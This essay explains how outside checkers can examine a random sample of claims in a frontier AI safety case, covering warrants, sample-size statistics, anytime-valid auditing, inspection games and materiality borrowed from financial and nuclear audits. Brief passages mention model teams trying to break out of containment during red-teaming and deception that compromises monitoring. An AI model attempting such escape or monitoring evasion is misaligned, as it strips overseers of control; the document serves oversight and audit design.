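# Checking a sample of the claims in an AI safety case, and what correlated errors do to the result

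## Safety cases, and why a checker might examine only part of one

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The system's developer writes it, and an outside body such as a regulator decides whether the argument holds. The UK nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*), and it later spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. It has drawn interest in AI since 2024. Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two developers of the most capable ("frontier") models, refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks.

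A safety case for a frontier model may contain far more claims than an outside checker has time to examine. If the checker examines only some of them, it is hard to know what to conclude about the rest.

### The parts of a safety case

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes the inability argument, in which a developer argues that a model could not cause a particular harm in any realistic setting, even if nobody monitored it. Suppose, for example, that a developer wants to release a model and has to show that it will not enable a catastrophic cyberattack.

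The top claim, or conclusion of the case, might be that the probability of such an attack during one year of deployment is below 0.1%. It depends on subclaims, which a checker can examine one at a time. One subclaim is that a red team (people employed to attack the system) has worked out the strategies an attacker might follow and used them to build proxy tasks, which are smaller tests such as breaking into a mock network. Another is that the model fails these tasks, even after the developer fine-tunes it (trains it further) on human demonstrations of how to pass. The case also claims that this kind of fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has, and that the model will stay incapable through the year as users attach new software to it. The evidence consists of test transcripts, scores and training records.

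A warrant is a statement that certain subclaims or evidence are enough to establish the claim above them. One warrant in the example is that a model that fails the proxy tasks cannot carry out the real strategies. Another is that the strategies on the red team's list are the ones that matter. Clymer and colleagues think this second warrant is hard to justify because a red team is unlikely to consider every strategy.

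A safety case can easily leave out warrants. Feakins and colleagues criticise one AI framework that puts evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no argument in between. A checker could re-run every test in such a case and confirm every score, and still not know whether the scores show that the claim is true.

A full case has many branches like this. A hypothetical case might have 200 subclaims in 20 groups of ten, with each group relying on one shared method or assumption. One group might contain ten test results that all depend on the same fine-tuning recipe. If that recipe fails to bring out the model's abilities, all ten subclaims may be false.

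### Why full checking may be out of reach

The most obvious reason to check only part of a safety case is its length. Anthropic has published sketches of safety cases for its own models and warns that a full one "could easily be hundreds of pages long". The system under review may include millions of running copies of a model, the software that monitors them, and the staff who read flagged outputs.

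Experts who can judge this material are expensive, and developers give them little time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates, with what it calls very high uncertainty, that a light audit of one system costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a broader one lasting several months costs $1 million or more. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the Astra model before release, but got four and cut the scope of its work. An independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more, according to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted.

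Suppose that properly checking one subclaim in the invented case takes two expert-days. Checking all 200 would then take 400 expert-days. A team of ten could check 20 subclaims in four business days and 100 in twenty. Even after twenty days, half the subclaims would be unchecked, and the team would not have started on the warrants.

Confidentiality also limits what a checker can examine. Brundage and colleagues report that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators could only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. But much of the evidence in a safety case is in model weights, training data, incident records and minutes of decisions. Developers guard these for commercial and security reasons, and privacy law or export controls sometimes restrict who may see them. Even a checker with ample time may have only a few people permitted to read a given branch of the case.

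AI systems also produce a growing part of the material. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of the company's strongest models that try to break out of its containment, which produces evidence that no human tester generated. Clymer and colleagues expect that as AI systems become too complex for people to assess, developers will end up using what they call deference arguments, in which a developer justifies the safety of one AI system by the judgement of another. If AI systems draft subclaims and collect the evidence for them, a developer can lengthen a case with almost no effort, while the checker still reads at human speed or has to trust an AI system to do the reading.

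### Three questions a sample might answer

Suppose a checker draws 20 of the 200 subclaims at random, examines them thoroughly and finds no error. People may want to use that result to answer three questions: how many of the listed claims are false, whether the top claim is true, and whether the developer's process will produce a sound case next time.

Random sampling works best for estimating how many claims are false, because the list is fixed and each claim on it is either true or false. The estimate is a range. If a checker examines 20 of 200 subclaims and finds them all sound, it is unlikely that half the list is false, but a few of the remaining 180 could be.

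That count does not determine whether the top claim is true. A single false warrant can invalidate a case whose subclaims are all true, while a dozen false subclaims may do no harm if they concern minor details. The top claim can also fail because of a danger that the developer never listed, and sampling the listed claims cannot reveal such a danger. Clymer and colleagues draw this concern from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who observed that safety arguments often omit important threats and that evaluators may not notice. They recommend that a third party write a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, for evaluators to read alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities including the UK Ministry of Defence have examined and rejected risk cases, and that the idea began as a replacement for safety cases, not a supplement to them.

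When a checker is assessing the developer's process, the 20 subclaims are examples of how its staff work. An error still counts against the process even if the developer corrects it within the hour and it no longer counts against the case. A good result applies to later work only while the staff, methods and systems stay much the same, and in AI they change fast. Brundage and colleagues point out that a new tool or a looser filter can change a system's risk even when the underlying model stays the same.

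Feakins and colleagues complain that AI safety cases mostly argue, after development, that tests found nothing wrong, whereas older industries also document the design decisions that made the system safe. A sample of claims from a case based mostly on such tests contains little evidence about those decisions.

### Who checks, as of December 2026

Outside evaluators of frontier AI still mostly test models, often in the days before a release. Brundage and colleagues describe the assessments of 2025 as one-off snapshots under confidential contracts, with some deeper access for government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. Outside reviewers less often examine a developer's whole argument, but Brundage and colleagues cite one example, a review by the nonprofit evaluator METR of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

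In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to employees'. Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to other firms. NPR found that the press releases did not address this possible conflict of interest.

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4), so that readers of an audit know how far they can rely on its conclusion. The scale draws on financial auditing, where accountants distinguish limited from reasonable assurance.

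| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can conclude | What may escape the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks; queries to several versions of one system, a few internal documents | No glaring problem in that system, if the company's statements are true | Gaps between documents and practice; abilities that only sophisticated testing brings out; any deliberate concealment |
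| AAL-2, moderate | Months; deeper model access, safety cases, interviews with staff | The company ran its tests as described and followed its own rules in the areas examined | Problems in unsampled systems or processes; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to models and records, continuous monitoring | The conclusion is highly likely to be true, and the auditor has directly verified every material part of the safety case | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself, or collusion among several parties |
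| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | The company complies, even on the assumption that it is trying to cheat | Entirely new ways of evading detection; compromised hardware supply chains |

The proposal sets AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. According to the proposal, nobody could yet audit at either of the two higher levels as of January 2026.

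Auditors start sampling at AAL-2, where they verify "most or all aspects" of a developer's safety cases but reproduce only a sample of its internal evaluations. They assume that the areas they sampled are representative. They would have grounds for that assumption if they chose the areas at random, but not if they chose them for convenience or at the developer's suggestion.

NPR reported in the autumn of 2026 that no law requires third-party evaluation, and that the European Union's AI Act only recommends it to large developers. Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits starting in 2028.

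The most prominent US commitment is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord with four layers of control: a company's safeguards on its models, an internal team that tests those safeguards, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The National Law Review notes that the accord doesn't set auditor qualifications, testing methods or reporting rules, and doesn't require companies to publish the results.

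On the same day, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, on the Chinese technology site IT之家, a developer would have to write a structured safety document before any frontier run of this kind. Several senior managers would review the document, and any of them could veto the run. An unanswered high-priority safety alert would pause the run automatically.

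The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's guidelines do not cover deployment. In them, OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will struggle to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the newsletter writer thezvi welcomed the list of safeguards but doubted that all of them together would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

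By 18 November OpenAI was saying that it had introduced safety cases and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI proposed that developers across the industry demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems. The reviewers named in these accounts are OpenAI's managers, its Safety Advisory Group and a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation. The September list also mentions audits, but the published summaries do not identify who would carry them out.

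The definitions of the four assurance levels, descriptions of the White House accord and press accounts of OpenAI's guidelines do not specify how many safety claims to check, how to sample them or what to do after finding an error. Brundage and colleagues do call for random sampling of logs and similar records at the highest levels of assurance, to catch a company that withholds information. Individual auditors may well have their own rules for sampling claims, but their contracts are seldom public.

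### The case for a sample, and the worry about false comfort

Checking only a sample of subclaims lets reviewers examine each one in more depth. The team of ten with four days can spend two expert-days on each of 20 subclaims or under two hours on each of 200, and two hours on a fine-tuning experiment allows little more than reading the developer's description of it. Random selection also protects against a problem Brundage and colleagues warn of, in which auditors drift toward what is easiest to inspect and away from what matters most for risk. Other fields have long accepted this tradeoff. Financial auditors test a selection of transactions, and factories accept or reject a batch of parts after inspecting a few.

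Sampling can also deter. A developer that does not know which subclaims the checker will draw has reason to prepare all of them with care. Let *f* be the fraction of the list that the checker examines and *s* the check sensitivity, the probability that a check exposes a claim as false when it is false. A developer that gains *G* from one false claim, and loses *L* if the checker exposes it, does better to be honest when

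*f* × *s* × *L* > *G*.

With a tenth of the list examined and a sensitivity of 0.8, the loss has to be more than 12.5 times the gain. The inequality applies only to errors that the developer knows about or could have avoided with more care, because a penalty can't deter people from mistakes they are unaware of making. Deterrence also requires a real penalty, and the White House accord has none.

Critics of AI audits doubt that penalties will be large enough to keep auditors honest. The accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of $745,000. In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl takes his main example from the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crash. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and a bank that did not get the top rating could go to a more compliant agency. Scholl expects private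 AI auditors to behave in the same way, offering the minimum that the rules allow, quickly and cheaply. He concedes that assigning auditors to developers at random would weaken the pressure to please developers, but says it would also remove the competition that is supposed to make private auditors improve their methods.

His argument is about who pays the auditor, so it would apply equally to an auditor who read every page. Sampling adds the danger that people will read too much into the result. Financial auditors call this the expectations gap. The public takes a clean audit as a guarantee that there is no fraud, but the auditor promised much less. Safety engineers have a related term, "paper safety", for safety cases that exist to rubber-stamp a decision.

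Even careful authors can obscure the fact that only a sample was checked. The example conclusion that Brundage and colleagues offer for AAL-2 begins "We independently reproduced the company's internal capability evaluations", although the method at that level is to reproduce only a sample of them. The lack of a sampling rule also adds to Scholl's worry, because an auditor who checks ten subclaims finishes sooner and charges less than one who checks a hundred, and both can truthfully report that they found no errors.

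## Listing the claims and deciding how many to check

A safety case consists of prose, diagrams and appendices, so somebody has to list its claims before a checker can draw a sample.

### Building and freezing the list

The person extracting the list starts from the top claim, writes down each thing it depends on as a subclaim, and repeats this for each subclaim until only evidence is left. Each step also needs a warrant, which is the rule that connects the subclaims and evidence to the claim above them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls this rule an "argument". If the developer left a warrant unstated, the extractor writes it out and asks the developer to confirm it.

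A language model could quickly draft the list of claims. But Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that AI-generated documents can look coherent even when no one really understands the system. Someone who knows the system still has to compare each entry in the list with the safety case.

In the invented case, extraction produces the 200 subclaims in 20 groups of ten. One group is the ten test results that share a fine-tuning recipe. Another describes how often the deployed system flags suspicious requests, and all ten figures come from one monitoring tool. Each group has a warrant, which is the claim that its ten subclaims establish a broader claim, such as that the model cannot break into a protected network. One more warrant connects the 20 broader claims to the top claim, so the claim list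 has 221 entries, made up of 200 subclaims and 21 warrants.

One false warrant can invalidate the case, so the checker examines all 21 warrants and takes a random sample of the 200 subclaims. Checking the warrants and 60 sampled subclaims at two expert-days each takes 162 expert-days, or a little over 16 working days for the team of ten.

Each entry needs to be specific enough for a checker to call it true or false. Lee and colleagues point out that different teams may mean quite different things by a "robustness claim". "The model resists fine-tuning attacks" is too loose to check. A much better wording is "After fine-tuning on 500 human demonstrations, the model breaks into the mock network in fewer than 2% of attempts". Loose wording favours the developer, who can reinterpret a claim after the checker finds a problem with it.

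Once both sides agree on the wording, they freeze the list. Freezing it is awkward for AI because safety cases may change often. Lee and colleagues propose software that updates the case after every round of testing, and they note that companies often build products on models that another firm can alter without notice. A checker can still sample the case, but the result applies only to the frozen version. If the developer corrects an entry after the freeze, the checker still scores the original wording.

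The sample is drawn after the list of claims is frozen, because a developer that knew which 60 claims would be checked could put all its effort into those and neglect the other 140. Neither side should be able to influence the draw. One way to ensure this is for the developer to first hand over a cryptographic fingerprint of the list, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. The two sides can then start a random number generator from a number that neither controls, such as the next public lottery result.

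If the developer refuses to show the evidence for a sampled claim, the checker should count that as a failed check, even if the developer has a legitimate reason such as privacy law. If the checker drew a replacement instead, a developer could keep every false claim out of the final sample by refusing to show the evidence for it.

### Omitted dangers and padded lists

Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, studied inspectors who may examine a fixed number of items, such as products from an assembly line or seismic events that might be nuclear tests. He warned that the inspected side may tamper with the population the inspector draws from. A developer can do this to a claim list by leaving claims out or adding filler, and can also do either by accident.

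Suppose the developer never considered that criminals might run thousands of copies of the model against one target. No subclaim covers that danger, so the checker cannot draw one that does, whether the sample is 20 subclaims or all 200. But the omission makes the warrant that the 20 group claims are enough to establish the top claim false, which is another reason to examine that warrant every time rather than only when it is drawn. To find the gap, the checker still has to think of the missing danger, which takes knowledge of how attackers work. The risk case that Clymer and colleagues recommend is one way to organise the search.

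Padding the list with trivial claims makes a random sample less likely to include a false one. If one of the 200 subclaims is false, a random sample of 60 has a 30% chance of including it. If the developer adds 200 trivial but true claims, such as the date of each test, that chance falls to 15%. The checker would have to check 120 claims to get back to 30%.

Padding also lowers the error rate without improving the argument. If ten of the original 200 subclaims are false, the error rate is 5%, and 60 checks have a 97% chance of finding at least one of the ten. After the padding, the error rate is 2.5% and the chance falls to 81%.

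The definition of a subclaim offers some protection, because it covers only statements that the argument needs. Before the freeze, the checker can remove any entry that the argument works without. This removes the dates, but it does not stop a developer from splitting one necessary claim about a test into ten necessary claims about its parts. The two sides therefore also have to agree on how finely to divide the case, for example one entry per experiment.

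### The chance of missing every false claim

Suppose the list has *N* claims, of which *D* are false, and the checker draws *n* claims to examine. Assume that examining a false claim always exposes it. Real checks miss some errors, so the figures that follow are a best case.

Write *C*(*a*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The checker can draw *C*(*N*, *n*) different samples, and in a simple random sample they are all equally likely. A sample misses every false claim only if all its members come from the *N* − *D* true ones, which can happen in *C*(*N* − *D*, *n*) ways. The chance of missing every false claim is therefore

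*P*(miss) = *C*(*N* − *D*, *n*) / *C*(*N*, *n*).

Statisticians call this a hypergeometric probability. The calculation is easier to follow if the checker draws one claim at a time. The first claim is true with probability (*N* − *D*)/*N*. If that claim is true, *N* − 1 claims remain, of which *N* − *D* − 1 are true, so the second is true with probability (*N* − *D* − 1)/(*N* − 1), and so on. Multiplying the *n* fractions gives the same answer as the formula.

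With one false claim, the product simplifies to 1 − *n*/*N*. To reduce the chance of a miss to 5%, the checker has to examine 95% of the list, or 190 of the 200 claims. With two false claims, the product is (200 − *n*)(199 − *n*)/(200 × 199), which first falls below 5% at 155 checks. The last column of the table gives an approximation for very long lists.

| False claims among 200 | Share of the list | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one | Checks needed on a very long list with the same share |
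|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 190 | 598 |
| 2 | 1% | 155 | 299 |
| 3 | 1.5% | 126 | 199 |
| 5 | 2.5% | 90 | 119 |
| 10 | 5% | 51 | 59 |
| 20 | 10% | 27 | 29 |
| 40 | 20% | 13 | 14 |

A modest sample works well for detecting a careless safety case. If a fifth of the claims are false, 13 checks will probably find at least one of them. But if a careful developer has made just one mistake, the checker has to examine nearly every claim to be confident of finding it.

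The approximation comes from the fact that removing a few claims from a very long list hardly changes the mix of those that remain. Every fraction in the product is then close to 1 − *p*, where *p* = *D*/*N* is the share of false claims, and

*P*(miss) ≈ (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

On a short list, each true claim checked noticeably lowers the fraction of true claims among those left, so the approximation overstates the chance of a miss and gives more checks than necessary. For one false claim in 200, it gives 598 checks, about three times the number of claims.

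The length of the list matters much less when the share of false claims stays the same. If 5% are false, a checker who wants a 95% chance of finding at least one needs 51 checks for a list of 200, 58 for a list of 2,000, and 59 for a list of unlimited length. If AI tools make safety cases much longer, checkers will therefore need few extra checks, provided that the number of false claims grows in proportion. If the longer case has only one false claim, the number of checks grows with the list, and a 95% chance of finding that claim among 2,000 takes 1,900 checks.

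The formula holds however the false claims are distributed, even if they are all in one group. But it gives the chance of a miss for a given number of false claims, and a single bad method can make ten claims false at once.

### What a clean sample rules out

After a clean sample, the checker wants to know how many false claims the list could still contain. Suppose the checker picks 60 of the 200 subclaims at random and finds none false. If nine of the 200 were false, a sample of 60 would miss all of them only 3.7% of the time. If eight were false, it would miss them all 5.4% of the time. By convention, the checker rules out any number that would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. The checker can therefore rule out nine or more false subclaims at 95% confidence, but not eight.

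Eight false claims would be 4% of the whole list but almost 6% of the 140 unexamined claims, where all eight would have to be. If a sample of 20 were clean, the list could plausibly still contain up to 26 false claims. The team of ten could check only that many in four days, even if it skipped the warrants. With a clean sample of 100, the list could plausibly contain up to four.

A shortcut called the rule of three gives roughly the same limits. Set the approximate chance of a miss, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, equal to 0.05 and take natural logarithms of both sides. The result is *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

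*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 60 clean checks, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/60, or 5%, which is ten claims in a list of 200. The exact limit is eight, lower than the estimate because the checker has already cleared almost a third of the list. After 20 clean checks, the estimate is 30 claims and the exact limit is 26. After 100, the estimate is six and the exact limit is four. The estimate is easy to work out in one's head and errs high, which is the cautious direction.

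The same arithmetic shows how much refusals can raise the limit. Suppose the developer refuses access to three of the 60 claims and the other 57 are sound. If the checker ignores the refusals and reports 57 clean checks, the limit is eight false claims, but counting the refusals as failures raises it to 22. The limit of eight would be right only if the developer's reasons for refusing had nothing to do with whether the claims were true, which the checker cannot verify.

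"95% confidence" means that on any list with nine or more false claims, the method would wrongly rule out the true number at most one time in twenty. This differs from a 95% probability that this particular list has at most eight false claims, because that probability also depends on what the checker had reason to believe beforehand.

Suppose the developer is known to be careful, and before sampling, the checker thinks the list is equally likely to contain no false claims or exactly one. A list with no false claims always gives a clean sample, while a list with one gives a clean sample of 60 with a probability of 70%. Even with perfect checks, a clean sample therefore lowers the probability that the list contains a false claim only from 50% to 0.7/(0.7 + 1), or about 41%.

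After twenty-four weeks of expert work, the checker is therefore far surer that the case does not contain many errors, but almost as unsure as before about whether it contains any. A limit on the error rate may be enough for a factory that makes cheap parts, since a buyer can return a defective one, but a safety case can fail because of a single important claim that is false.

### When to stop

The limits in the previous calculations hold only if the checker counts every check. Suppose instead the checker draws 20 claims and finds an error. The developer says the error was unusual, and the checker agrees to draw a new batch of 20 from the full list. They repeat this until a batch has no errors, and the checker reports only that batch.

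If 27 of the 200 subclaims are false, a single batch of 20 has a 4.7% chance of being clean, so one clean batch is enough to rule out 27. But the chance of at least one clean batch in ten is 38%, and if both sides are willing to keep checking batches, they are practically certain to get a clean one eventually. The same problem affects ordinary significance tests. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a researcher who checks the p-value after every observation, and stops once it is low enough, is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

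Looking at results early is harmless in one simple case. If the checker draws all 60 numbers at the start, works through them in order, and finds the first 40 claims clean, the checker can stop there and report the limit for 40 clean checks, which is 12 false claims. The checker can also stop at the first false claim if the only question is whether the case contains an error.

A checker who finds an error and wants to know whether the case is still mostly sound can use "anytime-valid" methods, which allow them to keep checking for as long as seems useful. These methods use a running score called an e-process, which Zhou and colleagues explain in terms of betting. The checker starts with a score of 1 and bets against a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the bets are fair or worse, so the expected score is at most 1 whenever the checker stops. The chance that the score ever reaches 20 is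 then at most 1 in 20, so a checker who rejects the hypothesis only at a score of 20 or more will wrongly reject it at most 5% of the time, however often they look at the score.

Suppose the hypothesis is that at least 5% of the claims on a long list are false, and the checker bets that the rate is 1%. Each true claim multiplies the score by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, and each false claim multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. The score reaches 20 after 73 checks if every claim is true, or after 113 if one is false. A fixed sample of 59 claims would support the same conclusion if all of them were true, but not if even one were false. Using the score takes 14 more checks when there are no errors, but it lets the checker continue after finding one.

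Zhou and colleagues designed their method for a looser audit, in which the auditor uses earlier results to decide where to look next. They audit AI systems, not safety cases. Their auditor looks for a "failure mode", which in their experiments means a group of inputs, at least 5% of the total, on which the system performs below a set threshold. In one experiment they used 448 graduate-level science questions and simulated a model with a weakness in chemistry. An auditor that knew about the weakness could prove it with 15 to 25 questions. Auditors that followed a fixed plan often missed it and passed the faulty model.

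The second experiment used a system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. Its output matched human readers' findings 88% of the time overall but only 58% in its worst category. An adaptive auditor learned to focus on the weak categories and usually needed fewer notes than the fixed plans to show that the system fell short.

Such an audit can end early only by failing the system. The auditor sets a maximum number of observations in advance, and Zhou and colleagues prove that no anytime-valid test can usefully declare a pass before the auditor has made all of them. Until then, an auditor who is about to find a failure may have the same results as one who never will. Even a pass at the end means only that this auditor's strategy did not find a failure. It supports a conclusion about the whole system only if the strategy would eventually find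 any failure that exists.

Zhou and colleagues add that results from arbitrary sampling cannot measure average performance. A checker who follows hunches through a safety case will probably find more errors than random sampling would, but cannot use the count to estimate the error rate for the whole list. It makes sense to do both and keep the results separate. After checking 21 warrants and 60 random subclaims, the team of ten would have 38 expert-days left in its twenty working days, enough to examine 19 more claims of its own choosing.

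### A developer who chooses where the weak claims sit

The analysis so far assumes that false claims are honest mistakes. But a developer may know which of its claims are weak and try to guess where the checker will look. Game theorists have studied this problem since the early years of arms control. In *Inspection Games over Time*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) define an inspection game as one in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether another party follows agreed rules it may want to break. They distinguish this from quality control, where no adversary acts strategically.

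A simple random sample is the checker's best defence if the developer wants to hide one false claim and all the claims matter equally. With 60 checks and 200 claims, the average chance of examining a claim is 30% whatever method the checker uses, so raising the chance for some claims lowers it for others. If the checker uses 40 checks on the 50 subclaims about hacking tests and spreads the other 20 over the remaining 150, each subclaim about hacking tests has an 80% chance of being examined, but each of the others has only about 13%. A developer who expects this will hide the false claim among the 150. In a simple random sample, every claim has a 30% chance, so the developer can't make the false claim less likely to be examined by choosing where to hide it.

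The freeze also matters here because a developer that submitted its safety case in instalments could see each check as it happened and decide what to do next. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspected party in this position, facing an inspector who has fewer inspections than periods to cover.

In the smallest example, the safety case arrives in two parts and the checker has time to examine only one. The developer gains 1 unit if a false claim goes undetected, loses 1 if it is detected, and gets 0 for being honest. If both parts arrive together and the checker picks one at random, a false claim has a 50% chance of being detected, so the developer gains nothing on average by cheating.

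If the parts arrive one after the other, the developer can safely cheat in the second part once the checker has used the only check on the first. But a checker who always waits leaves the first part unprotected. Von Stengel's formula gives a probability of one third for checking the first part. If the developer cheats there, it escapes two times in three, for an average gain of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. It can also wait and cheat in the second part only if it sees the checker use the check on the first, which gains the same average with no risk of being caught. Being able to watch and react therefore raises the developer's expected gain from zero to a third of a unit.

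The checker can do better by announcing the inspection plan and sticking to it, which *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls leadership. Without a commitment, each side must guess what the other will do, and in equilibrium the developer sometimes cheats. Von Stengel shows that if the checker publicly commits to the same random schedule, the developer behaves legally as long as inspections remain. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) reaches a similar conclusion for inspections that can raise false alarms, under what it calls reasonable assumptions.

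A checker of safety cases could therefore publish the sample size, the sampling method and the consequences of a failed check, and keep secret only which claims are drawn. If 60 of 200 claims will get perfect checks, the deterrence inequality implies that the developer does better to be honest about any one claim when the loss from exposure would be more than 3.3 times the gain from the false claim. Publishing the plan lets the developer calculate this before it writes the case. The commitment has to be credible, however, and a checker whom the developer pays and can replace may find it hard to impose the announced consequences.

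The simplest of these models treat one side's loss as the other's gain. *Inspector Leadership*, a book chapter on the subject, questions whether this is realistic, because most inspected parties obey the rules and both sides want to avoid false alarms. The same is probably true of AI safety cases. If a checker wrongly declares a claim false, the developer may have to delay a release, and the checker loses credibility in the next dispute. The checker therefore has good reason to let the developer respond to a finding before publishing it, as long as the response addresses the frozen wording of the claim.

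## Materiality: which false claims would matter

The calculations so far count every false claim equally, but a regulator would not. Getting the date of a test wrong would not change the decision to release a model, but being wrong about whether the model can break into a protected network may. An error is material if it is large enough, alone or with other errors, to change the decision that rests on the case. The idea comes from financial auditors, who also use it to design their samples.

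### How financial auditors decide what matters

UK auditors follow the Financial Reporting Council's *ISA (UK) 320* (2022). Under this standard, errors in a company's accounts are material if, individually or in total, they "could reasonably be expected to influence the economic decisions of users". The users are the investors, lenders and others who rely on the accounts, considered as a group. The international version, the IAASB's *ISA 320* (2010), has the same definition.

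The auditor sets the threshold while planning the audit, often as a percentage of profit or revenue, and revises it if new information comes up. The FRC gives 5% of pre-tax profit as a level that might suit a manufacturer. At that level, errors become material at £75,000 for a manufacturer with a pre-tax profit of £1.5 million.

An auditor who looked only for single errors of that size could miss four errors of £20,000, which together exceed the threshold. Auditors therefore work to a lower figure, called performance materiality, to leave a margin for undetected errors. In this example it might be £60,000. When they sample one set of records, such as unpaid invoices, they also set a tolerable misstatement, which is the largest error they will accept in those records. It can be equal to or lower than performance materiality.

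A small error can also be material because of its nature. A £5,000 bribe recorded as a consultancy fee would worry investors far more than a £5,000 mistake in the stationery budget. The FRC acknowledges that it is impractical for auditors to design procedures to detect every error of this kind.

ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance work other than audits of past accounts, defines two strengths of conclusion. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, and states that the information is free of material error. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk and reports only that they found nothing to suggest a material error. The information may still contain immaterial errors in either case.

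### Sampling in proportion to value

Monetary-unit sampling accounts for materiality by drawing individual pounds instead of whole invoices. Suppose customers owe the company £1.2 million on 200 invoices, 20 for £24,000 each and 180 for £4,000 each, and the tolerable misstatement is £60,000, or 5% of the total. By the rule of three, 60 draws without an error are enough to rule out an error rate of 5%, so the auditor needs to draw 60 pounds.

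To do this, the auditor lists the large invoices first and then the small ones in random order, and numbers every pound from 1 to 1,200,000. The auditor picks a random starting point in the first £20,000, takes every 20,000th pound after it, and examines the invoices that contain those pounds. A £24,000 invoice always contains at least one chosen pound because it is larger than the gap between them, while a £4,000 invoice has a one-in-five chance of containing one. The auditor examines all 20 large invoices and 36 of the small ones, 56 in total.

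If the company invented three of the large invoices, worth £72,000, monetary-unit sampling would always find them. A simple random sample of 56 invoices would miss all three 37% of the time. If the company instead invented 15 small invoices, worth £60,000, monetary-unit sampling would miss all of them about 3% of the time. A simple random sample would miss them all only 0.6% of the time, but only because more of the invoices it checks are small.

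The method is much worse at finding understated amounts. An invoice for £24,000 that the company recorded as £400 has only a 2% chance of being selected, and an invoice missing from the books can't be selected at all.

### How nuclear inspectors choose a sample size

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear plants to check that nobody has diverted material that could go into a weapon. Its inspectors cannot measure every container, so they start from what the agency calls a "significant quantity". *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reproduces the agency's definition, which is roughly the amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. For plutonium, this is 8 kg.

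In a technical manual, the IAEA (1982) gives a formula for the number of containers to inspect. Let *N* be the number of containers, *x* the amount of material in each, *M* the quantity of concern and β the accepted chance of missing its loss. The sample size is

*n* = *N*(1 − β^(*x*/*M*)).

The formula assumes that a diverter will tamper with as few containers as possible, because each one is another chance of getting caught. A diverter who empties containers completely needs *M*/*x* of them. Each escapes inspection with a probability of about 1 − *n*/*N*, so the probability that all of them escape is about (1 − *n*/*N*)^(*M*/*x*). Setting this equal to β and solving for *n* gives the formula.

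One example in the manual has 12,000 containers, each holding 20 kg of uranium, and a quantity of concern of 1,500 kg. To take that much, a diverter would have to empty 75 containers, and inspectors who accept a 5% chance of missing the loss need to check 470. In another example, 360 containers hold 0.375 kg of plutonium each, the quantity of concern is 8 kg, and inspectors need to check 48 containers.

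The formula is an approximation. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, by Krieger and Burr for the IAEA, found that an exact calculation requires the same number of samples or up to three fewer. The formula also assumes that all containers in a group hold the same amount, which is a more serious simplification. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* examines the case where the amounts differ, so the number of containers a diverter has to empty varies, as does the sample size needed to catch the diversion.

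With β at 5% and *x* much smaller than *M*, the formula reduces to checking about 3*x*/*M* of the containers. Monetary-unit sampling uses the same rule. For a £4,000 invoice and a tolerable misstatement of £60,000, it gives 3 × 4,000/60,000, or 20%, the one-in-five chance in the invoice example.

A diverter gains nothing by spreading the theft across several groups of containers. In one of the manual's examples, a diverter takes 600 kg from each of two groups and a combined 300 kg from three others. Inspectors would have about a 30% chance of missing the loss in any one of the two main groups, but only a 4.4% chance of missing it in all five groups. When the IAEA worked out the best plan as a game between inspector and diverter, it got nearly the same sample sizes, such as 479 containers instead of 470.

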